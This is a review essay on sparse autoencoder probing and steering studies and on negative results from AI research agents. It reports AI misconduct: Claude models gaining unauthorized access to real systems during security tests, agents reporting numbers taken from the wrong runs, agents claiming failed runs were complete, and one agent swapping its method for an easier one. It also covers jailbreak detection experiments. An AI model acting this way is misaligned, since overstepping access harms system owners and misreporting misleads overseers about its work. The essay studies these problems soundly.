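The autoencoder learns the W's and b's, and σ sets weak entries to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of nonzero entries in z, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each list accurately from only a few nonzero entries. The entries of z are called features, and ideally each stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model usually labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

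A linear probe is a simpler tool that needs labeled examples. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests and trains a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, to be high for the harmful ones.

Safety researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders because they need no labels. Nobody can collect labeled examples of a kind of deception they have not thought of, but an autoencoder might find it among a model's concepts. The most ambitious hope was for a complete list of those concepts, which people could search for dangerous ones.

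Autoencoders also offered a way to control models through steering. Steering means changing the activations while the model writes, for instance by adding a multiple of a direction v, so that x becomes x + αv. Each autoencoder feature has one such direction. If a feature stands for baseball, adding its direction should make the model write about baseball.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare a sparse autoencoder's features against, so researchers can only check whether the features help with some other task.

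### Detecting harmful intent

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, including requests with a jailbreak attached (text meant to trick a model into complying). The researchers expected autoencoders to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have little room to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A linear probe seemed more likely to learn them because it can use every activation.

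They therefore tested the probes on sources and jailbreaks not used in training. They also added instructions that made a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only how many words it contains.

| | Training and validation | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play | Two others |
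| Innocent instructions | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Put it in capitals, find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. A linear probe on its twentieth layer had an AUC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one.)

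Probes on one autoencoder feature did worse than the linear probe, although the best came close in some cases. Probes on five or more features, up to the maximum of 50, were almost perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Some of the loss came from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations. When the team trained linear probes on the copy (x̂) instead of the original activations (x), the AUC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar data but only 0.002 on familiar test data.

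### What the team did to make the comparison fair

The team found its first results disappointing and looked for faults in its set-up. It had trained the original autoencoders on ordinary text formatted as user prompts. This data included none of the model's own chat answers, so the autoencoders might have missed features specific to chat.

| What the team changed | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trained autoencoders on chat answers, either from scratch or by fine-tuning existing ones | Both helped by about the same amount, but neither matched the linear probe |
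| Details of fine-tuning | Reset different shares of the features first, or added the probe's own prompts to the data | No significant difference |
| Choice of features | Took those that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or let a penalized regression choose | Similar results |
| Where to read the activations | Took each feature's maximum over the prompt, or its value at the end of the user's turn | A small advantage for the maximum |
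| Accidental clues in the data | Removed differences in formatting between the two sources | Probably helped the linear probe |

The last repair to the data worked against the autoencoders. One of the best features for separating the two sources responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The autoencoder had succeeded in exposing this flaw, but cleaning the data then helped the linear probe by removing such misleading clues. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the comparison slightly, though they think they could have found the clues by other means.

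These checks make it less likely that poor training data or a bad choice of features fully explains the result. But the linear probe scored 0.999 on this task, which left almost no room for an autoencoder to do better, and no repair could change that. The team would have counted a near tie as encouraging, but the test could not have shown that autoencoders were better.

The team also could not say why the autoencoder did worse than the linear probe. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder is working properly and the probe is combining many concepts. Or the model may represent it as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. The first would be a fundamental problem and the second might be fixable, but Smith and colleagues write that the two are extremely hard to tell apart.

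They also write that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knows which tasks suit autoencoders best. Their pessimism came from several failures together, their own and those of other groups on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. If each failure had the modest Bayes factor of 1.9 from the earlier example and the experiments' faults were independent, four failures would raise a 50% probability to 93%. But at least three of the four relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from DeepMind, so a flaw in that collection could have affected all three.

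The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but said others should continue it. That decision needed much less evidence than a claim that autoencoders cannot work would, because the team only had to believe its time was better spent elsewhere.

### A result that became more negative with checking

In parallel, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test of probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page. They looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoders when there were few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift in the data, since ordinary probes should do poorly under those conditions.

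In their main comparison, they chose probes as a practitioner would. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the best one on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then added autoencoder probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. In normal conditions, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes brought no consistent gain in the harder conditions either.

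Kantamneni and Engels had wanted autoencoders to win, and at first they seemed to. In the companion post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" and give three examples:

- Autoencoder probes won on some very noisy datasets, but only when the team picked the best method by its test score. With validation scores, it could not tell in advance which method would win.
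- Features revealed faults in datasets, such as AI-written texts that ended in a period more often than human ones. An ordinary probe revealed the same faults when the team looked at which words it responded to most.
- Reading features across a whole text, instead of only at its last token, raised the share of tasks that autoencoders won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. When the team built one that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

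The third example is relevant to an earlier positive result. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using whole texts. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the baseline was too weak, or that the dataset was one of the few on which autoencoder probes do better. They could not tell which because they did not have the dataset.

They also found out why one of the probes failed. It relied on a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. This is better evidence than another low score because it identifies something the autoencoder had learned too narrowly.

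The comparison still gave ordinary probes more chances to do well. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five kinds of ordinary probe with ten settings each, but only one kind on the autoencoder features, and they accept that a better-optimized autoencoder probe might do better. They also tested eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

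### Whether probing tests what autoencoders are for

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to DeepMind's conclusion on different grounds, without faulting how the experiment was done. A member of the team had written that a complete and crisp list of concepts should have done better in the test. Marks answered that the experiment could not test whether autoencoders represent concepts crisply or break activations down completely. Even if an autoencoder did both perfectly, a probe on a few of its features might generalize no better than an ordinary probe.

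In his view, the experiment tested another hypothesis, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. If that hypothesis is false, the failure is evidence against this use of interpretability in general rather than against autoencoders in particular.

If even a perfect autoencoder would usually fail the test, a failure has a Bayes factor close to 1, so it is almost no evidence about the quality of autoencoders. More seeds, better features and cleaner data would not change that.

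A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so if linear probes can do it and autoencoders cannot, that counts against autoencoders whatever the reason. The researcher would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. The researcher also stressed that this test was only one of several reasons the team changed its mind, along with known defects such as missing features and a shortage of convincing successes.

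The reply is a good defense of the practical claim that current autoencoders are a poor way to detect harmful intent, but it is less convincing about the scientific claim. Smith and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they are much less sure that even an optimal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Marks also conceded that people who had hoped for an exhaustive account of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed, although he had never expected one.

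A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* made Marks's argument more specific by imagining an ideal autoencoder. A probe using its features could still do worse than an ordinary probe if the model did not represent the relevant concept at the layer tested, or if the concept combined more features than the probe was allowed to use. In both cases, an ordinary probe could still work by combining many weak signals. Someone who replied agreed that testing a single layer favored ordinary probes in principle, but doubted that it made much difference.

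These experiments lack a positive control, meaning an autoencoder known to have found the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues propose approximating one by repeating the test on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. If probes on the true features also fail to beat ordinary probes, Marks is right about the test. If they easily beat ordinary probes, the failures on language models are evidence against current autoencoders.

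Marks also described a test he would accept, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, with a language model ranking the features by relevance. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. Marks's own best example, in which he used autoencoder features to remove gender from a classifier of people's professions, also became weaker when deleting gendered words turned out to work well. He still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

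### A steering failure that shrank

The dispute over steering began in January 2025 with *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It takes concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tests whether each steering method can make a model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

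Prompting (telling the model to include the concept) scored 0.894 on average over two models and two layers of each, compared with 0.615 for fine-tuning with LoRA and 0.165 for autoencoders. Wu and colleagues blamed the autoencoders' low score partly on the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. When they instead chose the feature that best detected each concept in labeled examples, steering was slightly worse, scoring 0.157.

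Four months later, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered an explanation. Some features respond to a concept in the text the model reads, others make the model write about that concept, and few do both. For example, a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" at high strength, as if finishing the phrase, but did not make it write about anything primary. Labels describe what a feature responds to, so picking features by their labels will often turn up ones that cannot steer the model.

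Their test for the second kind takes one pass through the model. They amplify a feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," measure whether the words associated with that feature become more probable, and discard the features that score low. The table gives AxBench scores for the larger, 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
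| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, no features discarded | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, weak features discarded | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Autoencoders scored close to LoRA after Arad and colleagues discarded weak features, but the fourth row shows that the score had already risen before that step. At layer 31, this earlier rise accounts for three quarters of the total gain. They suggest that it arose because their test instructions differed from the original ones, which were not public, or because the judge was unstable. Each concept in the benchmark belongs to one feature, so discarding a feature also removes its concept from the autoencoders' average. The LoRA and prompting scores still cover all the concepts, including those that autoencoders handle badly.

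Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches, and also applied Arad and colleagues' test. For several forums, the features steered about as well as the LoRA reference, which scored around 0.6 on the same model. The features still performed worse than prompting.

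Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature, as Wu and colleagues describe doing for each concept in AxBench. This cannot explain the different results, even though Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all. They did search more finely, with 20 strengths instead of 14 and more answers for each, but the labels and the choice of features probably mattered more. When they steered 100 random features with the original labels, they broadly reproduced the low scores. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' test made only a modest difference.

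Their success is also limited to the 50 best-matched features in each forum, many of them for popular topics, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole collection. They could not steer another model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, well. That is also a negative result, and nobody has checked whether it is a false null.

The new features still score lower than prompting, mostly because steering damages the rest of the answer. They nearly matched prompting on the concept part of the score, but a model steered towards China, for example, answered a question about Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The judge also missed some successes, such as when it gave no credit for the concept "Spain" to a model that wrote its code comments in Spanish.

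How to choose features for steering is still an open problem. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that the usual method, taking the features with the highest statistical scores, sometimes did worse than replacing half of them with random lower-ranked ones. Adding features similar to the top-ranked ones helped. When the task was to make Llama 2 less toxic, this addition raised the success rate from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 71.4% for the better of two steering methods without autoencoders. They did not compare their method with prompting.

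### Which claims lasted

Checking moved the disputes over steering and probing in opposite directions, largely because researchers improved different sides of the comparison. Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen improved the autoencoder for steering and left the baselines as they were, while Kantamneni and colleagues kept improving the baseline for probing. Because of this familiar problem of unequal tuning, the steering results may now somewhat overstate how well autoencoders compare with the baselines, and the probing results may somewhat understate it.

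| Claim | First reported | What happened to it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder probes slightly beat ordinary ones | October 2024 | Fell as a general claim | 4 months |
| Autoencoders steer far worse than LoRA | January 2025 | Fell for well-chosen features on one model | 4 months to close most of the gap, 16 to draw about level |
| Prompting steers better than autoencoders | January 2025 | Held | Still true after 16 months |
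| Autoencoder probes bring no consistent advantage | February 2025 | Held in DeepMind's separate test | Within the same year |
| The faults of autoencoders are fundamental | 2025, as a possibility | Undecided | Still open |

The steering claim was slow to overturn because it took a long time to work out what had gone wrong. Wu and colleagues had suspected the labels from the start, but 16 months passed before Jørgensen and Hansen published a test with a different kind of label. The tests themselves needed little computing power. Arad and colleagues' test takes one pass through the model per feature, and Jørgensen and Hansen's whole experiment runs within a day on a single processor for most forums.

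### Priorities in late 2026

DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, changed direction before the question was settled. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and that it now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Another is that the company increasingly has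 to investigate why its models misbehaved. The team has also begun research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that applies a single linear map at each layer and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

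These changes of priority are weak evidence about autoencoders, since a team can leave a working method to pursue something more urgent. A more direct challenge came in autumn 2026 from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, there were never many mixed concepts for an autoencoder to separate. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to the leading laboratories' own models, whose designs are secret.

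## Negative results reported by AI research agents

People ran the experiments in the dispute over sparse autoencoders and argued about them in public. Negative results now also come from research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and report experiments with little human help. An agent can reject several ideas within a few hours, often after one short test of each, and someone who reads only its final report may not learn why.

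### Two research questions and two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers were not yet on the web. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for processors, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

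The graders rejected both papers. One, on controlling a language model's personality, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when a model has become unreliable, scored 1.

The detection question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model's accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from its training data. The agent had to design a detector for these drops that uses the model's internal workings and doesn't need the correct answers for the new data. It considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than four days left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model give a detector no advantage over methods that don't use them.

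Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen had also found that the signals the agent tried do not work, but rejected the inference that no signal can work. Even if the six approaches had been drawn at random from all possible ones, the formula for random searches gives a 95% confidence bound that allows up to 39% of approaches to work. The agent had also picked the six itself and tested them mostly on artificial changes to the data.

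The agent received the same criticism before it submitted. In the last review it requested, a subagent that saw only the finished paper objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Ten rounds of AI review each ended in a weak reject. In response, the agent added caveats and narrowed its wording, and it stopped with 59% of its model credits unspent.

The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It aimed to show that traits trained into a model also change its behavior outside the training, but dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. David Africa, who graded the paper, noted that the agent never got its models to behave harmfully, and thought this was largely because its training sets were small. Training data already known to cause misalignment would have made a good positive control.

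This agent then repeated its negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters before comparing its method fairly with the main alternative. When it finally gave a rival steering method the same training budget, the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the submitted version, the agent conceded that changing a model's weights works no better than steering its activations once the two methods have equal capacity. The agent needed only three processors for that comparison and could have run it before the larger repeats.

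Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Both agents had started with more attractive positive claims and replaced them with negative ones. Nguyen praised the detection paper's honest account of its limitations. Honest reporting makes a null result easier to check, but the experiment may still have been too insensitive to detect an effect.

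A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also worked on the detection question, running in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent wrote down its hypotheses in advance and found a real dataset that had changed over time or between places, which was an improvement. But it spent most of its credits trying different hypotheses and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly scaled up a candidate. Its experiments were again underpowered, and it again reported a negative result.

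Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The instructions required the agents to write a paper and did not let them abstain, which may have pushed the detection agent towards presenting its failures as a finding. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested. The study also does not show that AI reviews can recognize good research, because none of the reviewed papers deserved acceptance.

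The method also takes a lot of work to repeat. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each review takes days, even for people who already know the question well.

### Crashes, shortcuts and lost answers

An agent can also report that a method failed when the method never ran properly. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an agent that concluded that a method "doesn't scale" after its code ran out of memory. On further investigation, the agent found that the code was building a large matrix unnecessarily. Without that matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

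Zimmer and colleagues now instruct their agents to treat a crash as a bug in the code and to fix it before judging the idea. Another rule allows small runs only for catching bugs, not for drawing conclusions. They wrote each rule after seeing an agent make the mistake it forbids. They also saw agents drop ideas as too slow to implement, although writing the code typically took less than a minute. They report that the rules help, but did not test this with a controlled comparison.

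Some agents finish the experiment but replace the method with an easier one. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* reports four research projects by a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. One project was meant to test a new planning method based on tree search. When training kept timing out, the system simplified the code until it had a basic version of a standard reinforcement learning method, so a failure at that point would not show whether tree search works. In another case, the system kept testing its hypothesis although its baseline scored 95% below published results, when it should have gone back to check the code.

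An agent may also report a null result after its program fails to read many of the model's answers. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) asked agents to rediscover published findings without seeing the papers. One task came from a study that had found racial bias in GPT-3.5's medical predictions. An agent took 100 patient records, made five versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race, and asked GPT-3.5 to predict costs and lengths of stay. Its program could read only 182 of the 500 answers. The agent found no significant differences and concluded that GPT-3.5 did not predict higher costs or longer stays for any racial group.

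That experiment was far less sensitive than one would expect from its 500 prompts. If the answers were lost at random, only about 13 of the 100 patients still had both answers needed to compare two races. With 13 pairs, a difference had to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, for the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The agent listed the lost answers as a limitation but left its conclusion unchanged.

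Wang and colleagues instead say the agents failed on this task because they did not first remove other clues to race from the records. But this agent reported removing them, so the lost answers may better explain its null result.

Their list of common errors includes code that cannot extract the answers, so that every dataset scores zero, and experiments with very few samples. More often, agents failed because they chose an unsuitable design or drew conclusions that their data did not support. These agents date from August 2025 and ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

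Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives a small example of an agent wrongly reporting that something was absent. The company, which develops tools for training AI, let a Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex agent run separate experiments, then asked Claude to compare them. Claude answered that Codex had never repeated a result with different seeds. Codex had done so, but Claude missed it because it looked for file names ending in "_s2", while Codex's ended in forms such as "_seed2".

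### 153 attempts at one benchmark

Shadow evaluations examine a few runs in detail. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a single task. Each agent had to improve the optimizer and its settings so that a language model with 124 million parameters reached a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. Each agent had eight processors and no internet access.

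To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change. A program accepted the claim only if the average loss was so low that luck would produce a false record only about once in a thousand attempts. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Fewest steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Fewest steps after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
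| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 3,160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 |

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and the successful ones resembled methods already in the literature. According to Prime Intellect, the models differed mainly in how they tested ideas. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods based on one seed, took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded gains too small to set a record alone. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful idea, a way of normalizing the rows of a matrix, because of scaling bugs in its own code.

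Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. If a change lowers the expected loss by one standard deviation of the variation between seeds, it will still look worse than the baseline 24% of the time with one run per arm, 11% with three, and about 2% with eight. Records in this task come from combining many small gains, so an agent that drops ideas after one bad run will lose a good part of those gains.

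The noise estimate in the agents' rulebook was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss a little, because the processors' results are not exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models began to compare recipes on shared seeds.

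Some agents investigated a failure before accepting it. When Kimi K3 tried the optimizer Soap, the loss was 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for its existing recipe. The agent then tested its version of Soap on a tiny artificial problem with a known solution. After 400 steps, Soap had removed 21% of the initial error, while plain gradient descent had removed more than 99%. Soap's steps pointed almost at right angles to the correct direction, and the agent traced this to an average that its code had converted incorrectly.

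Fixing the bug lowered the loss to 3.57, so the bug had caused about four-fifths of the gap. The agent still rejected Soap, this time with better evidence. But poor settings could explain the remaining gap, since Wen and colleagues had found Soap sensitive to its learning rate.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the table suggests. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, for anywhere from under a day to more than eight days. The 224-step gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 after 24 hours is too large for run-to-run variation to explain easily.

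The link between good habits and good results is also only a correlation. A model that measures noise may be better at everything else too. An experiment could test whether the habits themselves help by forbidding weaker models to reject an idea based on a single seed and counting how many steps they save.

### Retesting old failures when the recipe changes

In this benchmark, a failed test of an idea is only weak evidence about whether the idea will work after the agent changes the optimizer or the learning rate schedule. The best models therefore returned to ideas they had set aside. Opus 5, for example, had set aside the optimizer setting β₂, but later tuned it again under a changed recipe, which gave it a new record.

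Positive results can also become outdated. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record because a new normalization step had made them useless. The strongest models regularly removed one component at a time from their current recipe to test which still helped.

When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that had each made things worse alone, and found some that helped together. One late retest of this kind saved 31 steps. Testing one change at a time can't find such pairs, but Zimmer and colleagues have good reason to require it. An agent that changes two things at once can't tell which one mattered. Running all four combinations of two changes (neither, each alone, and both) shows what each change does alone and whether they help together.

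An agent can't retest every combination of rejected ideas. Twenty ideas form 190 pairs, and testing each pair with three seeds would take 570 runs. The agent therefore has to guess which earlier failures a change to the training recipe is most likely to affect. Adding a normalization step, for example, is a good reason to retest any idea that depends on the size of the updates.

Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, from May 2026, probably contains a false null of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 runs on a similar version of the task. They did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer. Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some promising ideas too early, including Soap and a related method in the first round. By the last round, after the agents had seen newer human entries, both agents' best recipes used Soap on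 part of the network. The early rejection may have been right for the recipe used at the time, but it was clearly wrong as a general conclusion about Soap.

GPT-5.5 also sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling. The loss often drops quickly in that last phase, so a method that looks worse halfway through may finish ahead.

### A negative result that passed review

Agents can also produce negative results that hold up. Of the four projects in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth tested a way of detecting jailbreaks by giving a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak would create a conflict inside the model and so make its answers inconsistent.

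After the detector performed badly, the system looked for the reason and found that well-trained models refuse harmful requests in almost the same words every time. The detector treats consistent answers as a sign that a request is safe, so it does worse on models that refuse more reliably.

The resulting paper was a borderline acceptance at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with an AI as the main author, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. It passed correctness checks and a code audit. The experiment only involved sampling answers and analyzing them, with no training, so there were far fewer places where bad settings or bugs could go unnoticed. A checker can also test the paper's explanation directly by measuring how similar a model's refusals are, without searching through versions of the detector.

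People still chose the idea, gave advice while the experiments were running and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. In other projects, the same system had tended to declare success when its results were plainly broken. Kirgis and colleagues saw the opposite a year later, when the agents readily gave up positive claims and accepted their negative ones too soon.

Zimmer and colleagues describe another sound way to reach a negative conclusion. Their method for choosing which weights to remove from a language model sometimes failed catastrophically, and their agent found that it was mathematically flawed and could not be repaired. A correct argument of this kind covers every seed and setting, so a checker can verify the derivation instead of running a search.

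### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Anyone checking an agent's report also has to find out which run produced each number. If an agent copied the baseline's score into the row for the new method, the table would show a perfect tie, and both entries would match a score from a real run.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that AI research agents often report numbers that exist in their files but belong to a different experiment, measure or run. They studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check. They labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. A check that only searched the files for each reported number would have accepted 87–95% of the misplaced ones.

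One program also checks whether the text around a number points to the right source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a number it cannot verify is not necessarily wrong. The overall pass rate is also uncertain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

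An agent's statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in one coding tool, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a claim that the work was complete.

### Which faults shrink with stronger models

Basic engineering failures have declined the most. In *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best agent got an experiment's design, code and conclusion all correct, with code that ran, on only 0.5% of the tasks checked. A year later, the agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. The tasks are not directly comparable, but their differences don't explain such a large improvement.

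More capable models also seem to handle noise better, at least on the speedrun. As models improve, bad luck and crashes should cause fewer false null results.

There is less evidence of progress on overclaiming from too few tests. Wang and colleagues found this fault in agents from 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues found it again in Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet these two models ranked fourth and fifth on the speedrun, ahead of many models with much worse research habits, so the task probably explains some of the difference. A speedrun agent knows from the start that a better recipe exists, which gives it a reason to distrust its failures, and an automatic score rewards it for continuing. The detection agent did not know whether a working detector existed, and it had no score to reward it for trying another approach.

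The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that few current systems check whether an agent's comparisons are fair or its experiments have enough statistical power. It points out that publishing the code and results does not show that an experiment could have detected an effect.

Newer models do better on research tasks overall. In *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), an October benchmark of complete research projects, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on nearly every measure. These scores do not measure whether a model has become more careful about what it concludes from its failures. Repeating the shadow evaluations would test that more directly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with more papers and with models including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

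## What this means for safety research run by AI

Suppose two AI agents work for a company's safety team. One tests a new refusal method and reports that it does not help. If this negative result is false, the team may drop a useful technique. The other agent tests a model that the company plans to release and reports no dangerous behavior. If this null result is false, the company may release an unsafe model.

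### How much checking each one deserves

A team that wrongly drops a technique loses whatever the technique would have added. The loss can be large if every team drops the same idea, but another group can still pick it up later. If a company releases a model because a test missed a problem, the model starts acting in the world at once, and the company may learn of its mistake only when the model does harm. A company with a release date also hopes for a clean result, so it has little reason to look for a bug in the test.

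The stakes determine how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a company gains G by releasing a safe model and loses L by releasing a dangerous one. Releasing a model is profitable on average only if the chance that it is dangerous is below G / (G + L). If G is $1 million, that threshold is 10% when L is $9 million and 0.1% when L is $999 million.

Suppose a company puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5% before testing. To lower that to 0.1%, a clean result must be about 53 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, which is a Bayes factor of 53. A test with a 5% false alarm rate meets that standard only if it misses no more than 1.8% of dangerous models. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to plant dangerous behavior in 165 models and catch every one. Showing that a test catches at least 90% would take 29 models, again with no misses. By contrast,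 a team deciding whether to drop an ordinary technique can often act on a single failed run with a Bayes factor of 1.9.

A search that Anthropic ran in 2026 gives an idea of how much work a null result in safety research can take. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

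Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

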